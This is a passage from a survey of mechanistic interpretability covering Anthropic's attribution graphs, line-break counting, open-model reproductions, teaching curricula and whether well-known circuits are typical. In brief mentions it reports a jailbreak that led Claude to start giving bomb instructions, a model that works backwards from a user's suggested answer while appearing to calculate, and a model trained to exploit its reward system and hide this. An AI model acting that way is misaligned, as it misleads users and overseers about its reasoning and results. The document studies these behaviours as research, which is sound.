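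Ameisen and colleagues tested the routes by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the whole exact route but left the rough one mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits.

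When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku 3.5 how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as the graph for the short prompt. The researchers suggest that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to add by a separate process.

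The answer of 98 doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. Better evidence against carrying is that the feature for sums near 92 stayed active when the exact route was suppressed, since in the schoolbook method the tens depend on the ones. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude can report on only a small set of its representations, while much more processing goes on automatically. That would fit the addition case.

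The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 also fires in text that contains no sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it fires where an observation began at minute 6 and should end about 39 minutes later. It also fires in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model must predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This result is better evidence for a general adding mechanism than the original sum, because it confirms a specific prediction in an unrelated setting.

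### The other cases and their limits

The other seven studies cover a range of behaviour. Haiku 3.5 uses largely the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Given a pregnant patient's symptoms, it activates features for preeclampsia, which the prompt doesn't mention, and uses them to choose a follow-up question. By default, it declines to answer questions about people, but features for a familiar name suppress this refusal. It refuses to write an advertisement for mixing bleach and ammonia. In a jailbreak, it spells out "bomb" from the initials of other words and begins to give instructions before features for a harmful request make it refuse. When a user suggests an answer to a hard calculation, it works backwards from that answer while appearing to calculate. The last study examines a version of the model that researchers trained to exploit flaws in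 its reward system and to conceal this.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as successes that show a mechanism exists in some context, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The parts that the graphs leave out matter in several cases. In the jailbreak example, features for the start of a new sentence seemed to help the model begin refusing, but the effect ran mainly through attention, which the graphs hold fixed. Activating the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse to answer a question about Michael Jordan. Many interventions on this circuit also needed strengths far above the features' normal values, which the researchers took as a sign that they had found only part of the circuit.

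The published graphs also involve more human choice than those in the methods paper. The researchers tagged nodes of interest to keep them through an extra round of pruning and merged the error nodes at each token position into one. Readers can inspect the features behind each label, but the simplified diagrams make the mechanisms look tidier than they are.

### How Claude counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, October 2025) studies a task in which the geometry of the features matters more. Haiku 3.5 can continue text wrapped at a fixed width and break the lines in the right places. Its input is a series of tokens that doesn't directly show the page layout, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains and determine whether the next word will fit.

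Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents this count as a position on a curve in its activation space, and that each feature covers part of the curve. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. InceptionV1's curve detectors divide a loop of orientations in much the same way.

The model builds up the count from the lengths of the tokens. Attention heads then "twist" the curve, which lets the model compare the count with the width of the line. Imagine, as a simplification, that the model places both numbers on a circle, with the count c at angle cθ and the line width w at angle wθ. If a head rotates the count by a further dθ before taking a dot product, the score is

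score = cos((w − c − d)θ).

The score is highest when exactly d characters remain on the line. With d = 5 and a line width of 80, the head would respond most at the 75th character, and later layers could use this response to detect that the line is nearly full.

Gurnee and colleagues tested their account with causal interventions. They also found "visual illusions", strings of characters that disrupt the model's counting.

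The study partly addresses a complaint by Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen that transcoders break up geometric structure, which they made in the joint report by researchers from five organisations. It found that the separate features were pieces of one curve. But the graph for a single prompt would show only the few features active at one count, so the researchers had to compare many counts to see the curve.

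Two outside groups have looked for the curve in open models. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) reproduces part of the work on models including Llama 3.1 8B, though some of its results differ from Anthropic's. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* wraps long documents at set widths, measures how well different models predict the line breaks, and trains simple classifiers, called probes, to read the position from each layer. It found that model size alone did not determine how well a model did, and that automatically written descriptions can miss what a feature does when its activity rises and falls with position. The probes can show that a model contains the count, but interventions would be needed to show that attention heads use it as they do in Claude.

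### Reproducing the cases on open models

In May 2025, two months after the case studies, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced open-source code for making attribution graphs. Participants in the company's fellowship programme wrote it with Decode Research, which runs the website Neuronpedia. The main tutorial for the *circuit-tracer* library reproduces two of the Claude findings in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and runs on Colab GPUs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* hosts a public graph of the Dallas example for the same model.

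By the joint report in August 2025, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. EleutherAI and Goodfire, two other research organisations, had written their own versions of the method. Goodfire used it to study how GPT-2 completes a span of years with a later year. According to the joint report, these efforts reproduced many of the original findings and gave generally sensible graphs, though some parts were missing or impossible to interpret. The small models often did less interesting things than Haiku 3.5, so many of the Claude cases have no close counterpart in them.

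The Dallas result has the best support. *ADAG* (2026) notes that Arora and colleagues found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, which also recalls the state first and then its capital. They traced the circuit through ordinary neurons, without a transcoder. The two steps are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's method or a peculiarity of Claude.

*ADAG* tries to interpret attribution graphs without a human reader. It clusters components by what influences them and what they influence, has a language model describe each cluster, and scores each description by how well a simulator can predict the cluster's attributions from it. These scores allow human and machine labels to be compared on the same scale, which is hard to do with the hand-labelled diagrams of Claude. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* also automates the grouping.

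Researchers have also applied attribution graphs to new kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses them on models that process images and text, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) graphs only the computation that differs between a base model and its reasoning version. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the shape of a graph to check individual steps of written reasoning, on the theory that sound and faulty steps produce different patterns. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training cross-layer transcoders, which need much more memory than ordinary transcoders.

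### Whether the graphs match the model

The most serious criticism of attribution graphs is that the transcoder may reach the right output by a different mechanism from the model's. Critics have shown this on toy networks, and Anthropic's online interpretability journal, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, published its own toy example in July 2025. These examples show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is in real models.

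*DifFRACT* (2026) tests attribution graphs on FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator. The researchers switched off one feature at a time in the original model and measured the effect on every other feature in the graph. The graphs predicted these effects about as well as Ameisen and colleagues' graphs had in a similar test on a language model, where the rank correlation was 0.72. The features came from 86 graphs that the researchers had already used as case studies, so the result may not apply to graphs in general. Many edges could also be wrong even with a correlation of that size.

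Training transcoders to match the model's predictions more closely doesn't necessarily improve the attribution graphs. In the joint report, researchers gave GPT-2 transcoders further training of this kind. The divergence between the replacement model's predictions and the original model's fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graphs' replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

A preliminary note that Anthropic published in May 2026 offers more encouraging evidence. It reports that a feature's connections to later features predict whether changing that feature will steer the model's behaviour. Connections that were mostly artefacts of the transcoder would be unlikely to predict this.

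Anthropic's researchers have conceded most of the criticisms and addressed some of them in new work. A July 2025 study of attention explains why heads attend where they do, and the line-breaking study recovers geometric structure. The researchers describe the whole method as a stepping stone and doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term way to decompose a model.

### What an outsider can check

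Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the Claude cases, because Haiku 3.5 is a closed model. Anthropic published interactive versions of the graphs, so readers can look at the texts that activate a feature and judge whether a label such as "Texas" is fair. They have to trust Anthropic's account of the intervention results and of which prompts failed.

The models in the earlier studies, InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small, are public, so later researchers were able to find the missing curve detectors and the errors that the indirect-object circuit fails to reproduce. With Claude, outsiders can only try the same prompt on another model. If Gemma 2 2B doesn't plan its rhymes, that is only weak evidence that Haiku 3.5 doesn't either. Claims about abilities that only larger models have are therefore the hardest to check.

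From the case studies, researchers learn to start with a prompt, without a fixed hypothesis, and form one by reading the graph. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two, though testing it takes longer. Researchers can therefore examine many behaviours far more easily than when they spent months studying the curve detectors. They can also easily stop too early, because the method gives no score for how much of the behaviour a finished diagram explains.

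The best practice to copy from this work is the swap test. If the explanation of the Dallas prompt is right, replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California should change its answer from Austin to Sacramento. A wrong explanation would be unlikely to pass, because the test requires one particular answer out of thousands of possible words. Lindsey and colleagues published five such swaps for this prompt. A student could run the same test on an open model with hundreds of pairs of cities and states and count the failures.

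## What newcomers are taught, 2021 to 2026

Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives three examples of well-understood circuits: curve circuits, induction circuits and the indirect-object circuit. Nanda worked on the induction-head papers at Anthropic, later led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and wrote much of the material beginners use to learn these cases.

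### From papers to exercises

Anthropic published exercises and videos to go with its 2021 framework for transformers. In the exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread, learners write down the individual weights that make an attention head carry out a given algorithm. Anthropic's researchers had found that doing this themselves stopped them from glossing over points they didn't understand. The curve team had set itself the same kind of test on a much larger scale when it wrote curve detectors by hand.

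When the indirect-object paper came out in 2022, Nanda went through it on video with three of its authors in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*. He called the circuit it describes "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". They also listed open questions for newcomers, including whether dropout causes the backup behaviour and what the Negative Name Movers do on other text. McGrath and colleagues later studied the first question, and McDougall and colleagues the second.

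By 2024, a university course from David Bau's group at Northeastern had a chapter on induction heads, by Demidov and Goswami, and one on circuits, *Circuit Discovery*, by Yao and Prakash (2024). Both include notebooks that students can run. Yao and Prakash teach the indirect-object circuit and its three tests, then turn to a small transformer that finds paths through trees. Prakash comments that the tree study tests each part of its mechanism causally, but would be more convincing if it also tested the mechanism as a whole. Wang and colleagues set this standard in 2022, and Prakash applies it to a different problem, much as Kuhn said people learn from exemplars.

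### One exercise from start to finish

TransformerLens is an open-source library, originally by Nanda, that lets users record and change a language model's activations with a few lines of code. In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, Nanda retraces the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small:

1. Check that the model can do the task. On a sentence about John and Mary's trip to the store that ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", it gives "Mary" a probability of 70% and "John" under 5%.
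2. Choose a measure. Nanda takes four sentences and writes each one twice, with a different name repeated each time. The average logit difference over the eight prompts is 3.55. Using both versions cancels any general preference for one name, such as a built-in bias that raises "John" by 1 relative to "Mary".
3. Write down rival explanations. The model might gather both names at the end and have an MLP layer delete the repeated one, or an attention head might copy a name while other parts stop it from attending to the repeated one. If the first is right, MLP layers should write the answer, and if the second is right, attention heads should.
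4. Split the final logit difference into the contributions of each layer and head. Attention layer 9 supplies nearly all of it, mostly through heads 9.6 and 9.9, while 10.7 and 11.10 push the other way. This favours the second explanation.
5. Look at where these heads attend. Both kinds attend to the indirect object.
6. Find out where the earlier information comes from, by patching.

For the last step, the learner runs the model on the version of each sentence that repeats the other name, which turns the average logit difference into −3.55. The learner then restores the residual stream from the original run at one layer and one token position, and calculates

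score = (patched difference − (−3.55)) ÷ (3.55 − (−3.55)).

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original answer. With 12 layers and 15 positions, the whole map takes 180 patched runs. In the early layers, only the second mention of the subject matters. Around layers 7 and 8, the important information moves to the final token, where the S-Inhibition heads act.

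The exercise trains people to start at the output and find where a computation happens before trying to explain it. It is less effective at training them to commit to competing predictions in advance, because the answer is already known. Nanda admits to "cheating somewhat" in the third step and says the notebook skimps on rigour to find suggestive evidence quickly. A learner who stops there has found several of the important heads but hasn't tested whether they make up a complete circuit.

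### Why these cases spread

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a free online curriculum and a four- to five-week course taught in person. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes how Nanda's notebook was turned into ARENA's exercises on the indirect-object circuit. The course writer reproduced the main results over a weekend, then divided the code into tasks that each tested one idea. Path patching has many variants, so students begin with the simplest, which patches the direct path from one component to the final residual stream.

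According to the same post, a good set of exercises should cover an active area of research, teach both theory and coding, need little computing power, and end each section with a satisfying result such as a plot. Causal tracing, an influential patching method, didn't get its own set, partly because it required careful execution but offered few new ideas.

The indirect-object task meets these criteria unusually well. GPT-2 small is public and runs in a free online notebook. Each answer is a single token, so one subtraction measures success, and an experiment takes seconds or minutes. A student whose plot shows head 9.9 standing out can check that result against the paper. Induction heads are even easier to find, because any repeated string of random tokens will reveal them. The curve detectors also belong to a small public network, but much of the work on them consisted of looking at hundreds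 of images and reading grids of weights, which is harder to turn into a short coding task with an automatic check.

### The cost of a familiar example

Researchers who develop a method on a circuit they already know can adjust the method until it finds the heads they expect. ACDC and many later methods began with the indirect-object identification circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes the task because so many people had studied it, and balances it with tasks that nobody had studied. Researchers have also trained new networks for the task. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification*, a two-layer network with one head per layer does about as well as one with several heads. This clean result explains little about how GPT-2 came to solve the task while learning to predict text.

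The convenience of indirect-object identification can shape which questions students consider suitable. Most of what a language model does can't be reduced to a choice between two single-token answers, so students who have learned to start with a logit difference may overlook behaviour that can't be measured this way.

Teaching also simplifies the findings. Yao and Prakash write that backup heads become active only when the Name Movers are ablated, but Wang and colleagues had found that half of them already behave much like Name Movers in the intact model. Demidov and Goswami's informal explanation says the previous-token head searches for earlier copies of a token, but the induction head does this. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, still call induction heads "key to the ability to learn in context", although later experiments support this much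 better for the loss gap than for few-shot learning.

### Models that remember the published circuit

Language models have also learned the textbook cases. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that works out what each component of a known circuit does. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, designed its own experiments and made about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 judged how well its explanations matched those that human researchers had published for six circuits.

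The agent came fairly close to the human explanations. But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the indirect-object circuit from memory, without experiments or web access, its answer correctly listed the numbers of all three Name Movers, all four S-Inhibition heads and all four Induction heads. It also wrongly added two heads to the Duplicate Token class. GPT-5's answer was less accurate. It credited the work to Anthropic and described head 10.7 as lowering the score of the subject, when the head lowers the score of the right name.

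The agent's ordinary work gave little sign of this. Claude never said that it recognised the task, seldom used the paper's terms, and still misdescribed some heads. To find out how much it relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

Accuracy fell substantially once α was above 0.7, so the agent was using the evidence and not relying on memory alone. At lower noise levels, accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible through the noise.

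This makes the indirect-object circuit a poor test of whether an AI system can discover mechanisms. An agent that rediscovers it may have done good research, but the score can't show that. One easy precaution would be to shuffle the heads within each layer, which leaves the model's output unchanged but makes the memorised head numbers wrong. The agent would still know which roles to look for. An agent can also make an informed guess without having memorised the findings. On a task about which object is in which box, Claude said it didn't know the published circuit but still guessed an algorithm broadly like the one researchers had reported.

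The human answers aren't always reliable either. Researchers had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but in 150 samples of ordinary text it attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues therefore also tried a measure that needs no published answer. They swapped the weights of two heads and recorded how much the model's predictions changed, reasoning that heads with the same role should be interchangeable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human grouping of the indirect-object heads scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03 and random ones −0.28. The measure can show that heads belong together, but not whether anyone has described their role correctly.

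### Modular addition

Two other studies could serve as model cases, and both explain their networks more fully than the indirect-object circuit explains GPT-2. In 2023, Nanda and four co-authors published an analysis of a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around after 112 like hours on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples and much later learned to answer new ones correctly, a delay researchers call grokking. Filan (2023) interviewed Nanda that February about grokking, transformer circuits and induction heads.

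The trained network turns each number into an angle. For a few whole numbers k, it sets w = 2πk/113, represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, and combines them using

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

It then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), summed over the chosen values of k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single value of k would not separate the answers well, because the nearest wrong answer would score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. An answer that is nearly right for one k is usually far off for another, so summing the terms widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

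Nanda and co-authors used this explanation to measure the circuit during training and found that it formed gradually, well before accuracy on new examples suddenly rose. The explanation covers all 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, and a student can check it on every one. But the network does only modular addition and isn't a natural network, meaning one trained for ordinary use with no thought of interpreting it. It shows that a network can learn a neat algorithm, but not how often this happens in language models, which have to do many things with the same weights.

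### Weight-sparse transformers

In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported training transformers on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For a set of simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing the ability to do them. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with a similar training loss.

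One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One early neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Researchers can follow this language model's computation through individual weights, as they could with the curve detectors.

These networks are more natural than the one for modular addition, because they learn to predict real code. But the engineers imposed the sparsity to make them readable, and it makes the networks less capable. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable in networks with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They had only preliminary evidence that sparse networks could help to explain ordinary ones. For now, weight-sparse transformers are more useful as examples of a finished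 explanation than as a guide to how existing models work.

### The syllabus in 2026

In August 2026, Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, listed the course's contents from a self-taught learner's point of view. *New ARENA material*, an announcement from earlier that year, describes the recent additions. The cases now have these places:

| Case | Place in ARENA |
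|---|---|
| Curve detectors | No set of exercises of their own |
| Induction heads | Part of the introduction to interpretability |
| Indirect-object circuit | A set of its own, under circuits |
| Modular addition | A set of its own, with other toy models |
| Attribution graphs | Added to the set on circuits of learned features |
| Weight-sparse transformers | No set of exercises of their own |

ARENA still teaches induction heads and indirect-object identification, alongside newer material. Students now write the code for an attribution graph before using the *circuit-tracer* library. Other new exercise sets cover probes, models trained to misbehave, and written reasoning. The announcement calls the introductory set, which includes induction heads, "very useful groundwork" for some of this material. The course's README lists only the first two sets of the interpretability chapter as compulsory.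 That would make the indirect-object circuit optional, but Kaieda warns that the README may be out of date.

Advice on research has changed more than the syllabus. In September 2025, Nanda told beginners to spend at most a month on the basics and then start projects lasting one to five days. He still recommended learning activation patching, but called circuit analysis in the style of the indirect-object work a past fad. He said researchers would find the components responsible for a task and then be unable to take the analysis further, because heads and layers often had no single meaning. He said much the same about toy algorithmic tasks, including his own work on modular addition, but encouraged people to work with attribution graphs.

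*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in late 2025 that the Google DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now advises researchers to choose a task that measures progress towards a practical goal, and to try simple methods such as prompting and probing before complicated ones. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet can tell that it is being tested, in which adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. On this view, a complete circuit is worth finding only if it helps with something else, so the old cases are still useful for practising techniques but are weaker models for choosing a research project.

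Learners can also use AI systems. ARENA once asked students to do the exercises without coding assistants, but its 2026 announcement suggests that more people use language models to get through the material faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. Kaieda worked through the exercises with Claude Code and used it to set up further experiments, including one on why GPT-2 keeps working after losing an attention head. The risk is that a student who asks an AI system what head 9.9 does gets the published answer without running an experiment. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offer practice on problems without well-known answers. In most months, the lab releases a small network trained on a task, such as counting the distinct symbols in a list, and participants work out how the network does it.

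## Whether the famous cases represent typical computation

Curve detectors, induction heads and the indirect-object circuit give little evidence that most of what a network does can be explained in the same way. Students who learn from these cases could easily conclude that it can, because all three are things that people managed to explain.

### The selection argument

Researchers chose the famous cases partly because they looked easy. Olah's team picked curves because they are only slightly more complex than edges, and Wang and colleagues picked a task that a three-step procedure solves. Conmy and colleagues say that most researchers start with a clearly defined behaviour, whose circuit is easier to interpret than the mix of circuits behind a vague one. Successful studies are also much more likely to be published than unsuccessful ones.

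Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let E mean that current methods can explain a behaviour, and let "published" mean that a study of it appears. Then

P(E | published) = P(published | E) P(E) ÷ [P(published | E) P(E) + P(published | not E) P(not E)].

If researchers never publish failures, every published case is a success, whatever fraction of a model's behaviours they can explain. Suppose a model has 10,000 behaviours. Researchers could publish the same ten successes whether they could explain 9,000 of these behaviours or only 90.

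The argument shows only that published successes can't settle whether most behaviours resist explanation. But there are reasons to expect the chosen cases to be unusually easy. People mostly use neural networks for things that nobody knows how to program, whereas a few lines of code can do indirect-object identification by picking out the name that occurs only once. The famous language-model cases also each explain the prediction of a single token. People use these models to produce many tokens, and Barez and colleagues write that the computation behind such extended behaviour is still hard to identify and summarise.

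### The model-organism reply

Biologists learned a great deal about heredity from fruit flies without first showing that fruit flies are typical animals. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) also defends interpretability by comparing it to biology. Biological circuits are complicated and often specific to one organism, but they develop under constraints that produce common motifs, which researchers can reverse-engineer. Neural networks are also constrained, for example by their number of parameters and the size of their weights, so they should have common motifs too. On this view, people can fully interpret networks, but it will take about as much effort as biology does.

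*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) distinguishes two versions of universality. In the weaker version, models converge on analogous solutions that follow the same principles, but the particular features and circuits vary. In the stronger version, the features and circuits also recur across models.

Finding the same circuit in many models would show that GPT-2 small is a fair example of a language model, but not that indirect-object identification is a fair example of what language models do. To show that, researchers would have to find the circuit's parts in other tasks, preferably ones that nobody chose for their neatness. There is some evidence of this kind. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites the heads that different tasks share as a sign that findings about components generalise.

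### The same task in other language models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the indirect-object circuit through the training of the Pythia models. They first analysed the finished 160-million-parameter model and found much the same steps as in GPT-2 small. For each step, they then measured how much of the incoming influence came from the expected heads:

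share = effect of ablating the expected heads ÷ effect of ablating everything that could influence this step.

In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. The shares stayed steady once the circuit had formed, but the heads changed. In the smallest of these models, head 4.6 began to act as a Name Mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped after about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model still did the task.

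The 160-million-parameter model also did the task without Duplicate Token heads, which the larger models used. The copy-suppression heads in Pythia made the wrong name less likely, so they helped with the task, unlike those in GPT-2 small. A list of heads therefore describes one model at one point in its training, while the sequence of steps seems more general.

All the Pythia models share a design and a training set, so it isn't very surprising that their algorithms are similar. Tigges and colleagues also chose their four tasks because even small models can do them, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

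Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, compared six models from four families and ignored individual heads. Schiffman looked for a "core", a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries the information for a task. The method favours directions along which the activations vary a lot and to which the answer is sensitive. If h is the stream at one position, μ its average, and P the projection onto the core, the three tests replace h as follows:

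keep only the core: μ + P(h − μ)

remove the core: h − P(h − μ)

flip the core: h − 2P(h − μ).

The score is the probability that the model favours a name more strongly on a prompt where that name is correct than on one where it is wrong. A perfect model scores 1, a model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always prefers the wrong name scores 0.

Schiffman first took a core from the final token alone. It had between 7 and 21 dimensions, and flipping it reversed the answer in every model. Removing it did much less, with scores of 0.80 to 1.00, so the information evidently had other ways through. Schiffman then took a pair of cores, one at S2 (the second mention of the subject) and one at the final token. These are the results for the smallest pair that passed all the tests during the search, on new sentences with new names:

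| Model | Width of the stream | Core dimensions (S2 + final) | Core kept | Core removed | S2 flipped | Final flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 14 + 2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 12 + 37 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 24 + 38 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32 + 35 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 3,584 | 64 + 79 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
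| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,120 | 60 + 48 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The removal result is the weakest, because a score of 0.69 is well above guessing and the larger models can therefore still partly do the task without the core. The cores' exact dimensions also mean little, since the importance of the directions declines without a clear gap and Schiffman chose the cut-offs. Keeping the same number of principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, preserves performance almost as well as keeping the core. The cores stand out from these components mainly when Schiffman removes them or flips them at the final token.

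The link between the two sites is the best evidence that the models share a mechanism. For each model, Schiffman used ordinary activations to fit a linear map from the core at S2 to the core at the final token. When Schiffman replaced the S2 core with the core from a sentence that repeats the other name, the map predicted an average of 77% of the resulting change at the final token. A map fitted to another model predicted 60% after Schiffman aligned the two models' cores, and about 0% when the alignment was shuffled. In GPT-2 small, the S-Inhibition heads also carry information from S2 to the final token.

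This is good support for the weaker version of universality. The stronger version remains open because the method doesn't identify which heads perform the computation.

Schiffman also found that a single direction controls subject-verb agreement in all six models. Steering GPT-2 Medium along that direction made it continue the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal". But agreement is another grammatical task with a two-way choice. Schiffman acknowledges that finding a core requires a precise question in advance, so researchers can't yet use the method to explore a model without one.

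### How much the task determines the circuit

The symbolic version of the task in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* needs only two attention heads, compared with the 26 in the GPT-2 small circuit. Each input has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a final marker, after which the network must give the other name. A network with one head gives each name a probability of about 50%. In the two-head network, one head roughly adds the two names together and the other adds the difference between them:

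(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right.

The paper suggests that circuits in large models may be more complex than a task requires because the same weights have to serve many tasks. That is plausible, but the experiment also made the task much easier. It used only six names and 60 possible inputs, all of which appeared in every training batch, so the network never had to handle a new one. The repetition also always comes in third place. A network could therefore raise the scores of the first two names and lower the score of the third, without checking whether any name occurs twice. Accuracy fell to about 70% without position information, which suggests that the network relies on these fixed places.

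To find out what the other tasks contribute, someone could train one network only on the sentences Wang and colleagues used, train another on those sentences mixed with ordinary text, and compare the circuits.

Even so, the small network shows that knowing the task isn't enough to work out the circuit. GPT-2 small uses induction heads to point to the repeated name, and it probably would have had such heads without this task. Its circuit may therefore depend more on the heads it already had than on what the task needs. If so, people who guess a model's mechanism from how they would program the task will often be wrong.

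### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. It studied how the model finds the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified that answer. Small models can't do this. When the answer had to be given as a letter, a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the full model scored 68%.

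The usual methods worked well at first. Of the 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. Patching in these 45 alone recovered most of the model's performance. Some of them, the "correct letter" heads, attend to the correct answer's letter and copy it.

Lieberum and colleagues then investigated which features these heads use. They compressed the queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list. The number three isn't evidence for that guess, because four equally distinct options always need three dimensions once their average is subtracted. A better test was to replace the labels with random letters such as O, E, B and P, and the compressed version then recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads seem to represent partly the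 place in the list and partly the letters A to D themselves.

Other heads attended mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer was right. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that good benchmark performance may come from a mixture of parts that generalise and parts that don't. Even this was a favourable case, because they used only six subjects on which Chinchilla did especially well, assuming its circuit would be easier to find there.

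Later work found some of the same components elsewhere. Chinchilla has "content gatherer" heads, which bring information about the right answer to the end of the prompt, much like the heads of that name in GPT-2 medium. The work on Chinchilla, like the later study of multiple choice in Claude Haiku 3.5, explains more about how a model reports its answer than about how it arrives at one.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

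In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226-68=". A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, but this only shows where the computation happens. Nikankin and colleagues therefore examined individual neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the answer.

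Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. No single neuron determines the answer, but several together can narrow it down. As an invented example, suppose one neuron raises the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, another those of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 has its logit raised by all three.

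An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to such a rule. It counted a match when the prompts that activated a neuron overlapped enough with those the rule picks out. To test the rules causally, the researchers removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on arithmetic problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, more than on other problems.

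Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics", something between a general algorithm and a memorised table. This account explains the model's mistakes less well. They expected the model to fail where too few rules applied, but the sums it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right. Those neurons contributed slightly less towards the right answer. The rules are also categories that people devised. These models treat numbers up to a limit as single tokens, so a model that reads digit by digit might work differently.

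The later graphs of addition in Claude Haiku 3.5 look like a tidier version of the same idea. Whether arithmetic counts as a neat case depends partly on the level of description. It is easy to understand that many rough rules together single out the answer, but the full explanation is a catalogue of thousands of neurons. If much of what language models do is like this, researchers should not expect to explain it with a diagram of a dozen labelled boxes.

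### Success rates so far

Nobody appears to have taken a random sample of a language model's behaviours and reported how many they could explain. The closest is Anthropic's estimate that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, but its researchers chose those prompts themselves and judged the results informally. The 91% figure for arithmetic has a clear denominator, but it covers only the neurons that matter most for one kind of prompt.

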